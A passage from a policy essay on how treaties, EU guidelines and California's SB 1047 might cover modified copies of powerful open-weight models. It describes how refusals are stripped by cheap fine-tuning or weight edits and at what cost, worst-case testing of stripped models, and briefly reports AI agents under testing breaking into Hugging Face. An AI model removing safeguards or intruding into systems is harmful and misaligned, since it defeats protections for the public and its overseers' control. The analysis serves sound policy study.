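The obvious alternative is to judge a modification by its effect on the model. The EU's underlying test already does this, since it refers to a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a highly capable model's refusals could well count as a significant change in systemic risk, however little training it took. Practising lawyers have seen a similar mismatch between compute and capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that some institutions quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original training compute.

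Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026) proposes keeping a compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification introduces a new risk or amplifies an old one. It also proposes that the original developer and the modifier test their versions jointly. If the base model passes a test that the modified one fails, the modification is most likely at fault.

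Suppose a modification triggers duties if it adds at least 10 points, on the earlier scale, to the dangerous ability that users can get out of a model. Removing the ancestor's refusals raises that figure from 15 to 80 and so triggers duties. Fine-tuning on recipes normally would not, and a test based on compute cannot separate these two cases.

But if regulators compare each model with its immediate parent, someone could make seven changes worth 9 points each and take the model from 15 to 78 without triggering coverage. An exact copy of the stripped model would not trigger coverage either, because it scores the same as its parent. Comparing every model with the covered ancestor solves both problems, but regulators then have to establish which ancestor a model came from. Looking only at the change was attractive partly because it avoided that work.

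The other difficulty is that somebody has to run the test. Access may be a bigger obstacle than compute. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reached that conclusion after finding that a full audit of fine-tuning procedures like the ones it examined took minutes to hours of computing. Tests for help with biological weapons are also likely to need specialists and closely guarded questions. More importantly, a person who removes a model's safety training to misuse it will not submit it for testing, and a company whose harmless fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals might not realise it had anything to submit.

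A treaty body could reduce the testing by adapting a practice from medical regulation. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes when it authorises a device. The manufacturer may then retrain the device's software without a new application if it follows the plan and the result meets criteria fixed in advance. A treaty body could similarly approve common operations on a covered model, such as a standard 4-bit quantization, or fine-tuning on translations followed by a check that the refusals still work. This would suit companies that want to comply, but a treaty would still need a presumption to deal with anonymous uploads.

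### The rules applied to the five descendants

Suppose the ancestor existed before the treaty, and the cut-down model keeps 10 billion weights and is then trained by its maker on 200 billion tokens. That training takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP by the Commission's formula.

| Descendant | Training added (FLOP) | EU one-third rule | MIRI draft | Effect trigger of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | None | No new provider | No report | Not met |
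| Quantized version | None | No new provider | No report | Not met, unless the refusals weaken |
| Stripped fine-tune | At most 3.6 × 10^20 | No new provider | No report | Met |
| Merge | None | Probably no new provider | No report | Depends on whether the refusals survive |
| Cut-down model | 1.2 × 10^22 | No new provider | Advance report | Not met |

Under the MIRI draft, only the letter sorter's maker has to report anything, and the letter sorter is probably the least dangerous of the five. The stripped fine-tune is below the EU's threshold by a factor of about 93,000.

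The merge can be covered without anyone new becoming responsible for it. The European Commission counts the training of all the combined weights towards a merged model's total, so the ancestor's 10^26 FLOP alone puts the merge above the systemic-risk threshold. But the person who averaged the weights did no training. Even if the second parent's training counted as part of the modification, it would be less than a third of the ancestor's compute, assuming the treaty covers models from 10^25 FLOP upwards and the second parent was below that.

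None of the five reaches the one-third line, so their status depends on a treaty's rule for smaller changes. If models produced by such changes are uncovered, all five are exempt, including the exact copy, which nobody could sensibly intend. If they stay covered, the maker of the letter sorter needs a way to have it exempted after all. A treaty can still use a compute threshold to decide when a modifier takes on duties, but it needs a separate rule to decide whether the descendants that take the least compute to make are covered.

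## The case for holding the original developer responsible

If a treaty sets a modification threshold, someone still has to be responsible for the inexpensive changes that fall below it. One proposal assigns that responsibility to whoever trained and released the original model. Modified copies would still matter legally, but the original developer would have to address foreseeable changes before release, and people who modify the model would have no obligations unless they added a very large amount of training.

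The main argument is that the developer can act before release, when action is still effective. It can test a copy with the safety training removed and withhold the weights if that copy is too dangerous. Regulators would also have few parties to deal with, since companies that can spend $100 million on a single training run are rare and easy to find.

### SB 1047 and its four kinds of derivative

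California came close to adopting this approach in 2024 with *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047). Both houses of the Legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the veto a setback for oversight of large corporations.

The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Whoever did that much fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model and took on the full set of duties, much as a modifier does above the EU's one-third threshold. A state agency could revise the compute figures from 2027, but the dollar figures could change only with inflation or through a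 new law.

Below that level, a modified model was supposed to remain a "covered model derivative". The bill listed four kinds:

1. an unmodified copy of a covered model;
2. a copy that someone has modified after training in ways unrelated to fine-tuning;
3. a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, subject to a condition about cost;
4. a copy that someone has combined with other software.

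Unmodified copies are worth listing explicitly because an earlier version of the bill exempted derivatives from most of its requirements and counted exact copies as derivatives. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it onto different hardware and claim the exemption for the copy. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

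Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The protocol had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications. Before release, the developer had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

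Some duties applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer had to protect these against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents affecting them within 72 hours. The developer of an open-weight model therefore had to think in advance about copies on other people's computers, but did not have to be able to shut them down. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could face a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and for later ones up to 30 percent.

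### Changes that use no new data

The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". It defined post-training modification more broadly, as changing a model's capabilities by any means, such as removing safeguards or giving the model tools. Changing the weights without new data is therefore a modification unrelated to fine-tuning, and the bill attached no compute or cost condition to such changes.

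Quantization mostly fits this description, since it rounds the model's existing weights. But a very good quantization leaves the model's capabilities unchanged, so a lawyer reading the description literally could deny that it modifies them. Some methods also run sample text through the model to choose the rounding, which arguably exposes the model to data.

Merging uses no data either. Another clause of the bill uses the phrase "other software, including other models", so a merged model probably counted as a copy combined with other software. The word "copy" is an awkward fit, though, because an equal average of two models generally doesn't have the same weights as either one. The bill also set no minimum for how much of a merged model had to come from the covered model.

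People can also suppress a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without further training. Because this is not fine-tuning, the edited model would have been a derivative no matter how little the edit cost.

### The ten-million-dollar condition

A copy fine-tuned to remove its refusals might not have counted as a derivative. Clause (f)(3)(A)(i) of the official text includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, this leaves out every fine-tune that cost $10 million or less, including one that cost $200. The definition also covers unmodified copies and copies with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, but a $200 fine-tune is neither, so it would be covered only if someone had also combined it with other software.

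At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, $10 million buys at most 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million. So the clause would include only fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $17 million, and there may never have been one.

This was probably unintended. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, also treats fine-tunes below the compute threshold as derivatives. The clause had no cost condition in June 2024. Nathan Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill's author added the $10 million threshold in August so that people who spent less on fine-tuning would have no obligations. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The drafters probably put the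 new figure into two clauses when it belonged only in the one that turned a large fine-tune into a new covered model.

A court might have read the clause according to its evident purpose. Developers would also still have had to test for cheap fine-tuning, because the protocol had to address post-training modifications, and the definition of those modifications has no cost condition. But their duty to take reasonable care over derivatives would have been open to dispute when the fine-tuning was cheap, which was the case that worried the bill's supporters.

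The wording leaves another gap if computing gets cheaper. If 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost less than $10 million, a fine-tune slightly above that amount would cost too little to count as a new covered model and use too much compute to count as a derivative. With H100 chips running at top speed, this would happen once each chip rented for less than about $1.19 an hour.

Treaty drafters can avoid both gaps by stating the conditions only once. The treaty would specify when a modified model becomes a new covered model and classify every other copy or modified version as a derivative. It would also help to test the draft on extreme cases, since the mistake in SB 1047 is obvious as soon as one considers a $200 fine-tune.

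### Testing a modified model before release

OpenAI ran this kind of test in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, though no law required it to. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and note that other developers had estimated the possible harms of recent open-weight releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what it can do once someone has removed the refusals.

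The researchers made private versions of the model. They removed the refusals from one, and in others they also tried to raise its ability in biology or cybersecurity as far as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. That budget is just below SB 1047's $10 million threshold, so the study covered roughly the range of changes for which the bill's drafters apparently wanted to hold the original developer responsible.

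They compared the modified versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from other developers. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They used the comparison with other open-weight models to estimate how much the release would add to what people could already download.

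With its refusals removed, the model complied with almost all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a modified version scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20 percent. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this ability. But the modified model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols and scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it led by a point. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with web browsing. No version beat o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity,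 and the company released the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, since their data covered only some of the relevant skills and their software tools were simple. They did not modify the competing open-weight models, so the comparison understates what those models could do after the same treatment and probably overstates what gpt-oss added, by an unknown amount. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points. The researchers also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a dangerous level of ability.

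A legal duty to test would have two further problems. First, developers may choose their own tests and have an interest in the results, as OpenAI did. This is a reason for SB 1047's requirements that developers keep records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated and hire outside auditors. Second, methods of modifying models will improve after release, so the yearly re-evaluation of safeguards that SB 1047 required could reveal a new danger too late.

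### Control and reasonable care

Critics of SB 1047 objected that developers would be held responsible for acts they could not control and would stop releasing weights. Responding to an earlier draft, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers might be liable for how other people used their models, and that the user who intended harm should be liable instead. Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and six other Democratic members of Congress warned Newsom that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, called the bill "more harmful than helpful".

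The June draft made the original developer responsible for a model's safety through fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the model's original compute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was not sure that any developer could guarantee this. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated these at roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the GPT-4 figure.

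Supporters could reply that the final bill did not demand a guarantee. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard of what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. Whether a developer met that standard depended partly on the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The bill also excluded harms that the developer's model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin gives the example of an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be liable for that attack, but it could be if its model had materially helped.

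This answers the complaint about guarantees. A developer that had carefully tested a stripped version and found little danger would have a good defence, even if someone later used the model to do harm. But the standard would still push some developers to withhold weights. If tests showed that a stripped model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer could hardly call it reasonable to publish the weights, knowing how cheaply anyone could remove the refusals. Unless safeguards can survive modification, reasonable care would amount to a ban on releasing such a model. Supporters would say this is what the rule is for. Models with ambiguous test results are more troubling, because a cautious company might withhold them even though a court would have allowed their release. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows that a developer can do worst-case testing and still publish, but OpenAI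 faced no liability under SB 1047, and the model had tested below the company's own limit.

California's next attempt, SB 53, avoided the argument. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

### A developer outside the treaty

If the ancestor's developer has closed down or is in a country that has not joined the treaty, there is nobody to carry the duty, even though people in member states can still download the weights. The warning that companies would leave California also applies to a treaty, because a developer that moves to a non-member state takes its future models outside the treaty's reach.

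A treaty could transfer the duty to whoever first offers the model to the public in a member state, as product-safety law often does with importers. For an open-weight model, this might be a hosting site or a cloud company. It would have the weights and could test a version with the safety training removed, though it would know less than the developer about how the model was trained. If the test had to match the multimillion-dollar attack that OpenAI's researchers imagined, many hosts would refuse the model rather than pay for the test. The treaty body could also test the model once and publish the result so that hosts wouldn't have to repeat the work. Neither arrangement would stop downloads from foreign sites.

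### The rule applied to the five descendants

Suppose the ancestor took slightly more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train, so that SB 1047 would have covered it.

| Descendant | Status under SB 1047 | What its original developer could test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Derivative, as an unmodified copy | Everything, by testing the ancestor |
| Quantized version | Derivative, as a modification unrelated to fine-tuning | Common quantizations |
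| Stripped fine-tune | Literally not a derivative, since it cost under $10 million | The ancestor without its refusals |
| Merge | Probably a derivative, as a copy combined with other software | Merges with a few likely partners, but not all |
| Cut-down model | Unclear, since its maker both removed weights and fine-tuned the rest | Little need, since it can do less than the ancestor |

None of the people who made these five models would have had a developer's duties under the bill. The maker of the letter sorter would not have needed to test it or apply for an exemption, which is an advantage over the illustrative clause for inheritance by default. But neither the person who stripped the refusals nor a site that hosted the result would have had any duties. Once the original developer had taken reasonable care and released the weights, nobody would have had to take the stripped copy down.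 A treaty meant to make hosts remove such copies has to give hosts duties.

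## The case against inherited status

A treaty can give hosts duties that do not depend on what a model descends from. Some opponents of inherited status would judge each model by its own abilities. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 moves in this direction. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of cyber ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the organisation Tech Against Terrorism.

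Others would regulate what people do with models. In a 2024 brief, Stanford HAI advised policymakers to focus more on overseeing downstream use, sharing information and reducing risk than on whether a model is open or closed. The brief does not discuss treaties, but its reasoning applies to them too. If customers can undo a closed model's refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service, a regulator can learn little about the danger from the model's category. The brief recommends warning customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning and giving them a way to restore those safeguards. It gives the example of a company that customises a model for a school app without realising that this has removed the safety measures. Under use-based regulation, that company would have to meet the standards for children's products, whatever model it started from.

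Opponents of inherited status argue that few descendants are dangerous, that the dangerous ones add little expected harm, that coverage would prevent little of that harm, and that coverage costs a lot. Each argument concerns one term in a rough comparison. Let p be the fraction of descendants that are dangerous, L the expected harm each dangerous one adds, q the fraction of that harm that coverage prevents, and b the cost of coverage per descendant, including any useful work it prevents. Covering every descendant by default is worthwhile only if p × q × L > b. Suppose, using invented figures, that one descendant in a thousand is dangerous, that each dangerous one adds $10 million of harm, and that coverage prevents a fifth of it. Coverage then prevents $2,000 of expected harm per descendant. A registration form would cost less than that, but the $5,600 retraining test in the illustrative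 clause would cost more if every maker had to pay for it.

### Most descendants are harmless or weaker

PewDiePie, a popular YouTuber, has built the kind of modified copy that opponents of inherited status have in mind. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils 'uncensored' Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, he fine-tuned an Alibaba model with nine billion weights to search the web and handle email and calendars on a home computer. He removed its refusals, though he says he made an exception for harm to oneself or others. He favours small models trained for a particular setup and sees no point in using a giant one for basic tasks.

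Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program that removes refusals from models, argues that even fully stripped models are harmless in themselves. Removal "turns a model into an answering machine", he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. *Guardrails Under Test* also notes that some stripped models perform measurably worse than the originals.

But PewDiePie's model would probably never come under the treaty. By the European Commission's formula, a model with nine billion weights reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 185 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 70B. A treaty with that threshold would not cover the Alibaba model unless Alibaba had made it from a larger covered one, so its descendants would not inherit covered status. The relevant p is the share of dangerous models among descendants of covered models,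 which could be much higher than the share among all models. A copy that fell from 80 to 60 on the earlier scale would be weaker than its ancestor but still above the treaty's threshold of 50.

"Harmless" can also mean either that a model is used harmlessly or that it lacks dangerous abilities. A recipe assistant fine-tuned from the hypothetical ancestor is harmless in the first sense because its owner wants recipes, but it probably keeps nearly all of the ancestor's dangerous ability. It may also have lost some refusals, since Stanford HAI describes experiments in which fine-tuning on benign data weakened them, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. The argument therefore works better for regulating use than for judging each model by its abilities, because a regulator who tested the recipe assistant's abilities would have to cover it.

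### Lawful uses of models that do not refuse

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which then needed to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards hindered the analysis. It finished the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that using its own machines kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company.

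Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones", according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR republished by WXXI News, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, similarly says models without refusals can help catch criminals and aid cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, says police could use them to simulate possible attacks.

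The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence for models stripped of safety training than it first appears, because the company used Z.ai's original release. The incident shows the value of having a capable model on one's own machines, but not whether defenders need copies without safety training. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

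Safeguards that depend on what users say about themselves can block legitimate users and let harmful requests through. They blocked a genuine victim in July, and in tests by Tech Against Terrorism, changing the stated purpose of a request from harm to research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. An obvious remedy is to check who the user is, and OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict their strongest cyber models to vetted users. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at Robert W. Baird quoted by CNA, wants companies to control who gets which capabilities rather than abandon safety. But defenders need this permission in advance, and OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack.

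The objection from lawful use is mainly to the duties that come with coverage, rather than to coverage itself. A model stripped of its safety training is useful to a security team because it still has the dangerous ability, so regulators who judged it on its own would cover it too. The team needs a right to hold and use a covered model, which a treaty could grant through a standing licence for incident responders and police. If the treaty banned stripped copies outright, b would include every investigation that the ban slowed or caused to fail, and the objection would be strong.

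### The risk a model adds

Weidmann told NPR, in the report that WXXI News republished, that an AI system is a tool for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. His comparison raises the question of marginal risk, which is the expected harm if a model is available minus the expected harm if it is not, all else being equal. On this view, a regulator who wants to restrict a model must show that this difference is large. Showing that the model answers dangerous questions is not enough, because the answers might also be in a library.

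Terrorism researchers have made a more careful version of the argument. *Guardrails Under Test* summarises an earlier article in the same journal. According to that article, AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they can do, and many of the feared threats rest on worst-case reasoning.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how much more help AI models give with terrorism than web searches do. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to single questions with no follow-up. The testers used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much more the model had supplied. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public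 sources, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

This is better evidence than a list of alarming answers, but it has limits. One answer was enough to count a model among the 15. The testers graded text and did not compare people who had a model with people who had only a search engine, so the results do not measure how many would-be attackers would get further with a model. The organisation also counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, with over 70 deaths, but the count does not show that the attackers would have failed without that help.

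The pilot provides less evidence about the harm from removing refusals. Only two of the 27 models were copies with refusals removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. But the 27 models together fully refused only 57 percent of requests, so models that still had their safety training also gave a good deal of help.

A regulator also has to decide what to compare a model with. Suppose a web search gives an attacker 10 points of dangerous ability on the earlier scale, the best stripped model people can already download gives 75, and the stripped fine-tune of the hypothetical ancestor gives 80. The fine-tune gives an attacker 70 points more than a web search but only 5 more than the best model already available.

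Once someone has published that fine-tune, a second copy of the same ancestor with its safety training removed adds no further risk. A regulator who assessed each copy's marginal risk separately would cover the first and clear all the others. Removing any one copy would achieve very little, but removing all of them could reduce the risk. It therefore makes sense to measure the marginal risk of the whole group, which is easiest to define by common ancestor.

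The demand for evidence therefore applies mostly to the decision to cover the ancestor. A treaty should not cover the ancestor or its copies if the ancestor without its refusals adds no significant risk. If regulators have shown that it does add significant risk, they already have most of the evidence they need to cover a copy fine-tuned to remove those refusals.

### What regulators can reach

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, warned after the Hugging Face attack that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers keep capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage", CNA reports. Opponents of inherited status can argue that covering modified copies would have the same effect, because law-abiding people would register or delete their copies while criminals would keep theirs unregistered.

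This is largely right for private copies. Someone who runs a stripped model at home has no account for a company to close, nobody else keeps a log of the requests, and no state can search every disk. Weidmann is also preparing to keep his program available if hosting sites remove stripped models.

*Guardrails Under Test* points out that a model with 2.8 trillion weights is too large for an individual's hardware. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 chips, slightly more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep outside monitored facilities. Heavier quantization or chips with more memory would lower that number. Still, smaller models are easiest to run privately, and people who want the most capable ones will often have to rent computers or pay someone else to run the model.

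Public hosts are easier to regulate because they are run by companies with staff and addresses, and they already have rules. Hugging Face prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' copy of its rules, *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It can remove models and suspend accounts. GitHub, the code-sharing site, bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks already causing technical harm. It tries not to remove security research that has both good and bad uses, and where feasible it makes any restrictions on such material temporary. GitHub's rule is close to what supporters of regulating use want, because it depends on how people use the material.

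Hugging Face has applied its rule unevenly. In early October 2026 it took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available to anyone who accepted its conditions, as were models that other people advertised for attacks. The company did not explain the difference. A rule based on what a model is designed for gives uploaders a reason to change the description, since they could repost the same weights under a name that does not mention attacks.

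A host has more control when it runs the model itself. Hugging Face's "Spaces" let visitors try models on the company's cloud, where it could filter requests and results. In June, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine leading image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven produced a topless version on request. Hugging Face prohibits sexual images made without consent, but only 3 percent of the Spaces in the audit checked their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, told IBTimes UK, for *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*, that the platform left safeguards entirely to individual developers. These were image tools, not language models, but the result matters for anyone who would rather regulate use, because that approach relies on the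 same companies to notice misuse. In this case, the company did little to enforce its own rule, although it had the technical control to do so.

Outside pressure can change a host's behaviour. In May 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing models, banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to payment companies and new laws. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users then organised to save the models and uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. The ban mostly moved the files from one site to another. A treaty could bind hosts in every member state, but not hosts elsewhere.

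Paid online services are the easiest to regulate. At the end of August 2026, a startup in Palo Alto launched a modified GLM-5.3 with most refusals removed. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports the company's claim that its models still will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers use the model through a browser or an API, so the weights stay on computers the company controls. The company's co-founder says the service lets defenders imitate attackers and "move as fast as possible". SC Media reports that some security firms find such models useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. The company offers customers an optional moderation system and says it is working on preventing violence, but it had no robust identity checks at launch.

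No US federal rule requires any of this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. The company's remaining limits show that an operator can restrict a stripped model. A state could require the company to check customers' identities, keep records and refuse help with weapons, and could cut off its payments if it did not comply.

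A law could impose these duties without inherited status by applying them to any service that offers a model above a certain level of ability. But enforcing it would require determining each model's ability, and the startup could replace its model whenever Z.ai released a new one.

### Whether the argument is really about release

If nobody can recall a downloaded model, the last reliable point of control is the decision to publish its weights. Suppose the developer has not yet released the hypothetical ancestor. Exempting its descendants would not make the release safer, because people could still strip the refusals and keep the result. If the developer's worst-case test shows that the ancestor is too dangerous, the fact that it can't be recalled is a reason to withhold it. If the test finds little danger, there is no good reason to cover the ancestor or its descendants.

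The argument supports exempting descendants only when a dangerous ancestor is already public and most people who would misuse it get their copies privately. Covering descendants would then prevent almost no misuse, so even a small burden would be too much. For now, hosting sites and online services make models stripped of safety training much easier to obtain. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from unrestricted distribution on a mass scale. The argument is also weak for closed models, because a customer's fine-tuned version stays on the developer's machines.

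Not everyone who accepts that releasing a model is irreversible wants fewer releases. *Guardrails Under Test* calls open models one of the field's most valuable developments and asks developers to test, before release, whether their safeguards resist removal. Irreversibility also protects users from losing access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans from using its strongest models, and the company took them offline for everyone because screening users was too complex. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that this increased interest in open models, which neither a company nor a government can withdraw. A country that depends on AI may reasonably value that security more than it fears a few copies with their safeguards removed. This is a reason to accept the risks of release, but a treaty that accepted them could still restrict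 what hosts and services offer.

### The five descendants without inheritance

| Descendant | Status if regulators judge each model by its own abilities | Effect of rules on use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Covered, since the ancestor's test results apply to identical weights | Services that offer it must watch for misuse |
| Quantized version | Uncovered until someone tests it, then probably covered | The same, though more people can run it privately |
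| Stripped fine-tune | Uncovered until someone tests it, then covered | Services must add their own safeguards; private misuse is punishable afterwards |
| Merge | Uncovered until someone tests it, then uncertain | Depends on what people use it for |
| Cut-down model | Uncovered, and a test would probably confirm this | Almost none, since it only sorts letters |

The maker of the letter sorter does best under this approach, with no application to file and no test to pay for. The fine-tune stripped of its safety training is harder to deal with. As with the effect trigger, its maker has no reason to request the test that would bring it under the treaty, and anyone can change a few weights to produce a new, untested file. Rules on use would reach a company that sold access to the stripped model, but they would reach a private user only after an attack, which is late if the attack involves a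 biological weapon.

Suppose a host receives the stripped fine-tune with a description that names its ancestor, as uploaders often provide to attract downloads. The host knows that the ancestor is covered and that removing refusals usually takes away little ability. If ancestry doesn't count, the host must ignore this and wait for a test. An opponent of inherited status could let the host restrict the model provisionally because of its ancestry, but the maker would then have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. That is very nearly the same as letting the model inherit covered status by default and removing the status if the maker can show this.

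## What it costs to remove safety training, and what capability remains

A host that restricts a fine-tune without refusals because it descends from a covered model assumes that almost anyone can afford to remove refusals and that removing them leaves most of the original model's ability intact. These two claims make up premise 2 of the argument for covering every descendant. Researchers have tested both, though mostly on models smaller or older than those a treaty would cover.

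### The cost of removal

In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, for under $200, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises related experiments in which Llama 2-Chat models went from refusing all unsafe instructions to refusing about 1 percent. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a team compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents.

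In 2024, researchers removed the refusals of Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on one GPU. That much computing costs a dollar at the rental price assumed earlier, and it is far below every compute threshold in existing law. The $200 assumed for the stripped fine-tune would be a high estimate for a model of that size.

By May 2026, removing safety training no longer required a data-centre chip. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, and that the altered model answered questions the original had refused. The Financial Times did not measure how often the altered model complied or how much capability it had lost, so its test is mainly evidence that the safeguards are easy to remove.

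The skill needed to remove safety training has probably fallen more than the price, which was already low. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that removal once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average person. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR, in a report republished by WXXI News, that work once reserved for a senior data scientist can now be done on a $400 laptop. A laptop that cheap can presumably run only a small model. Google called removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

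WXXI News reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered by the most common method of removing safety training, up from about 600 in 2024. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose program automates removal, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded them 13 million times. These are his own figures, and one person can account for many downloads. The Hugging Face count omits models altered in other ways and does not separate large models from small ones, so it doesn't show how many dangerous modified copies exist.

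### Ability before and after removal

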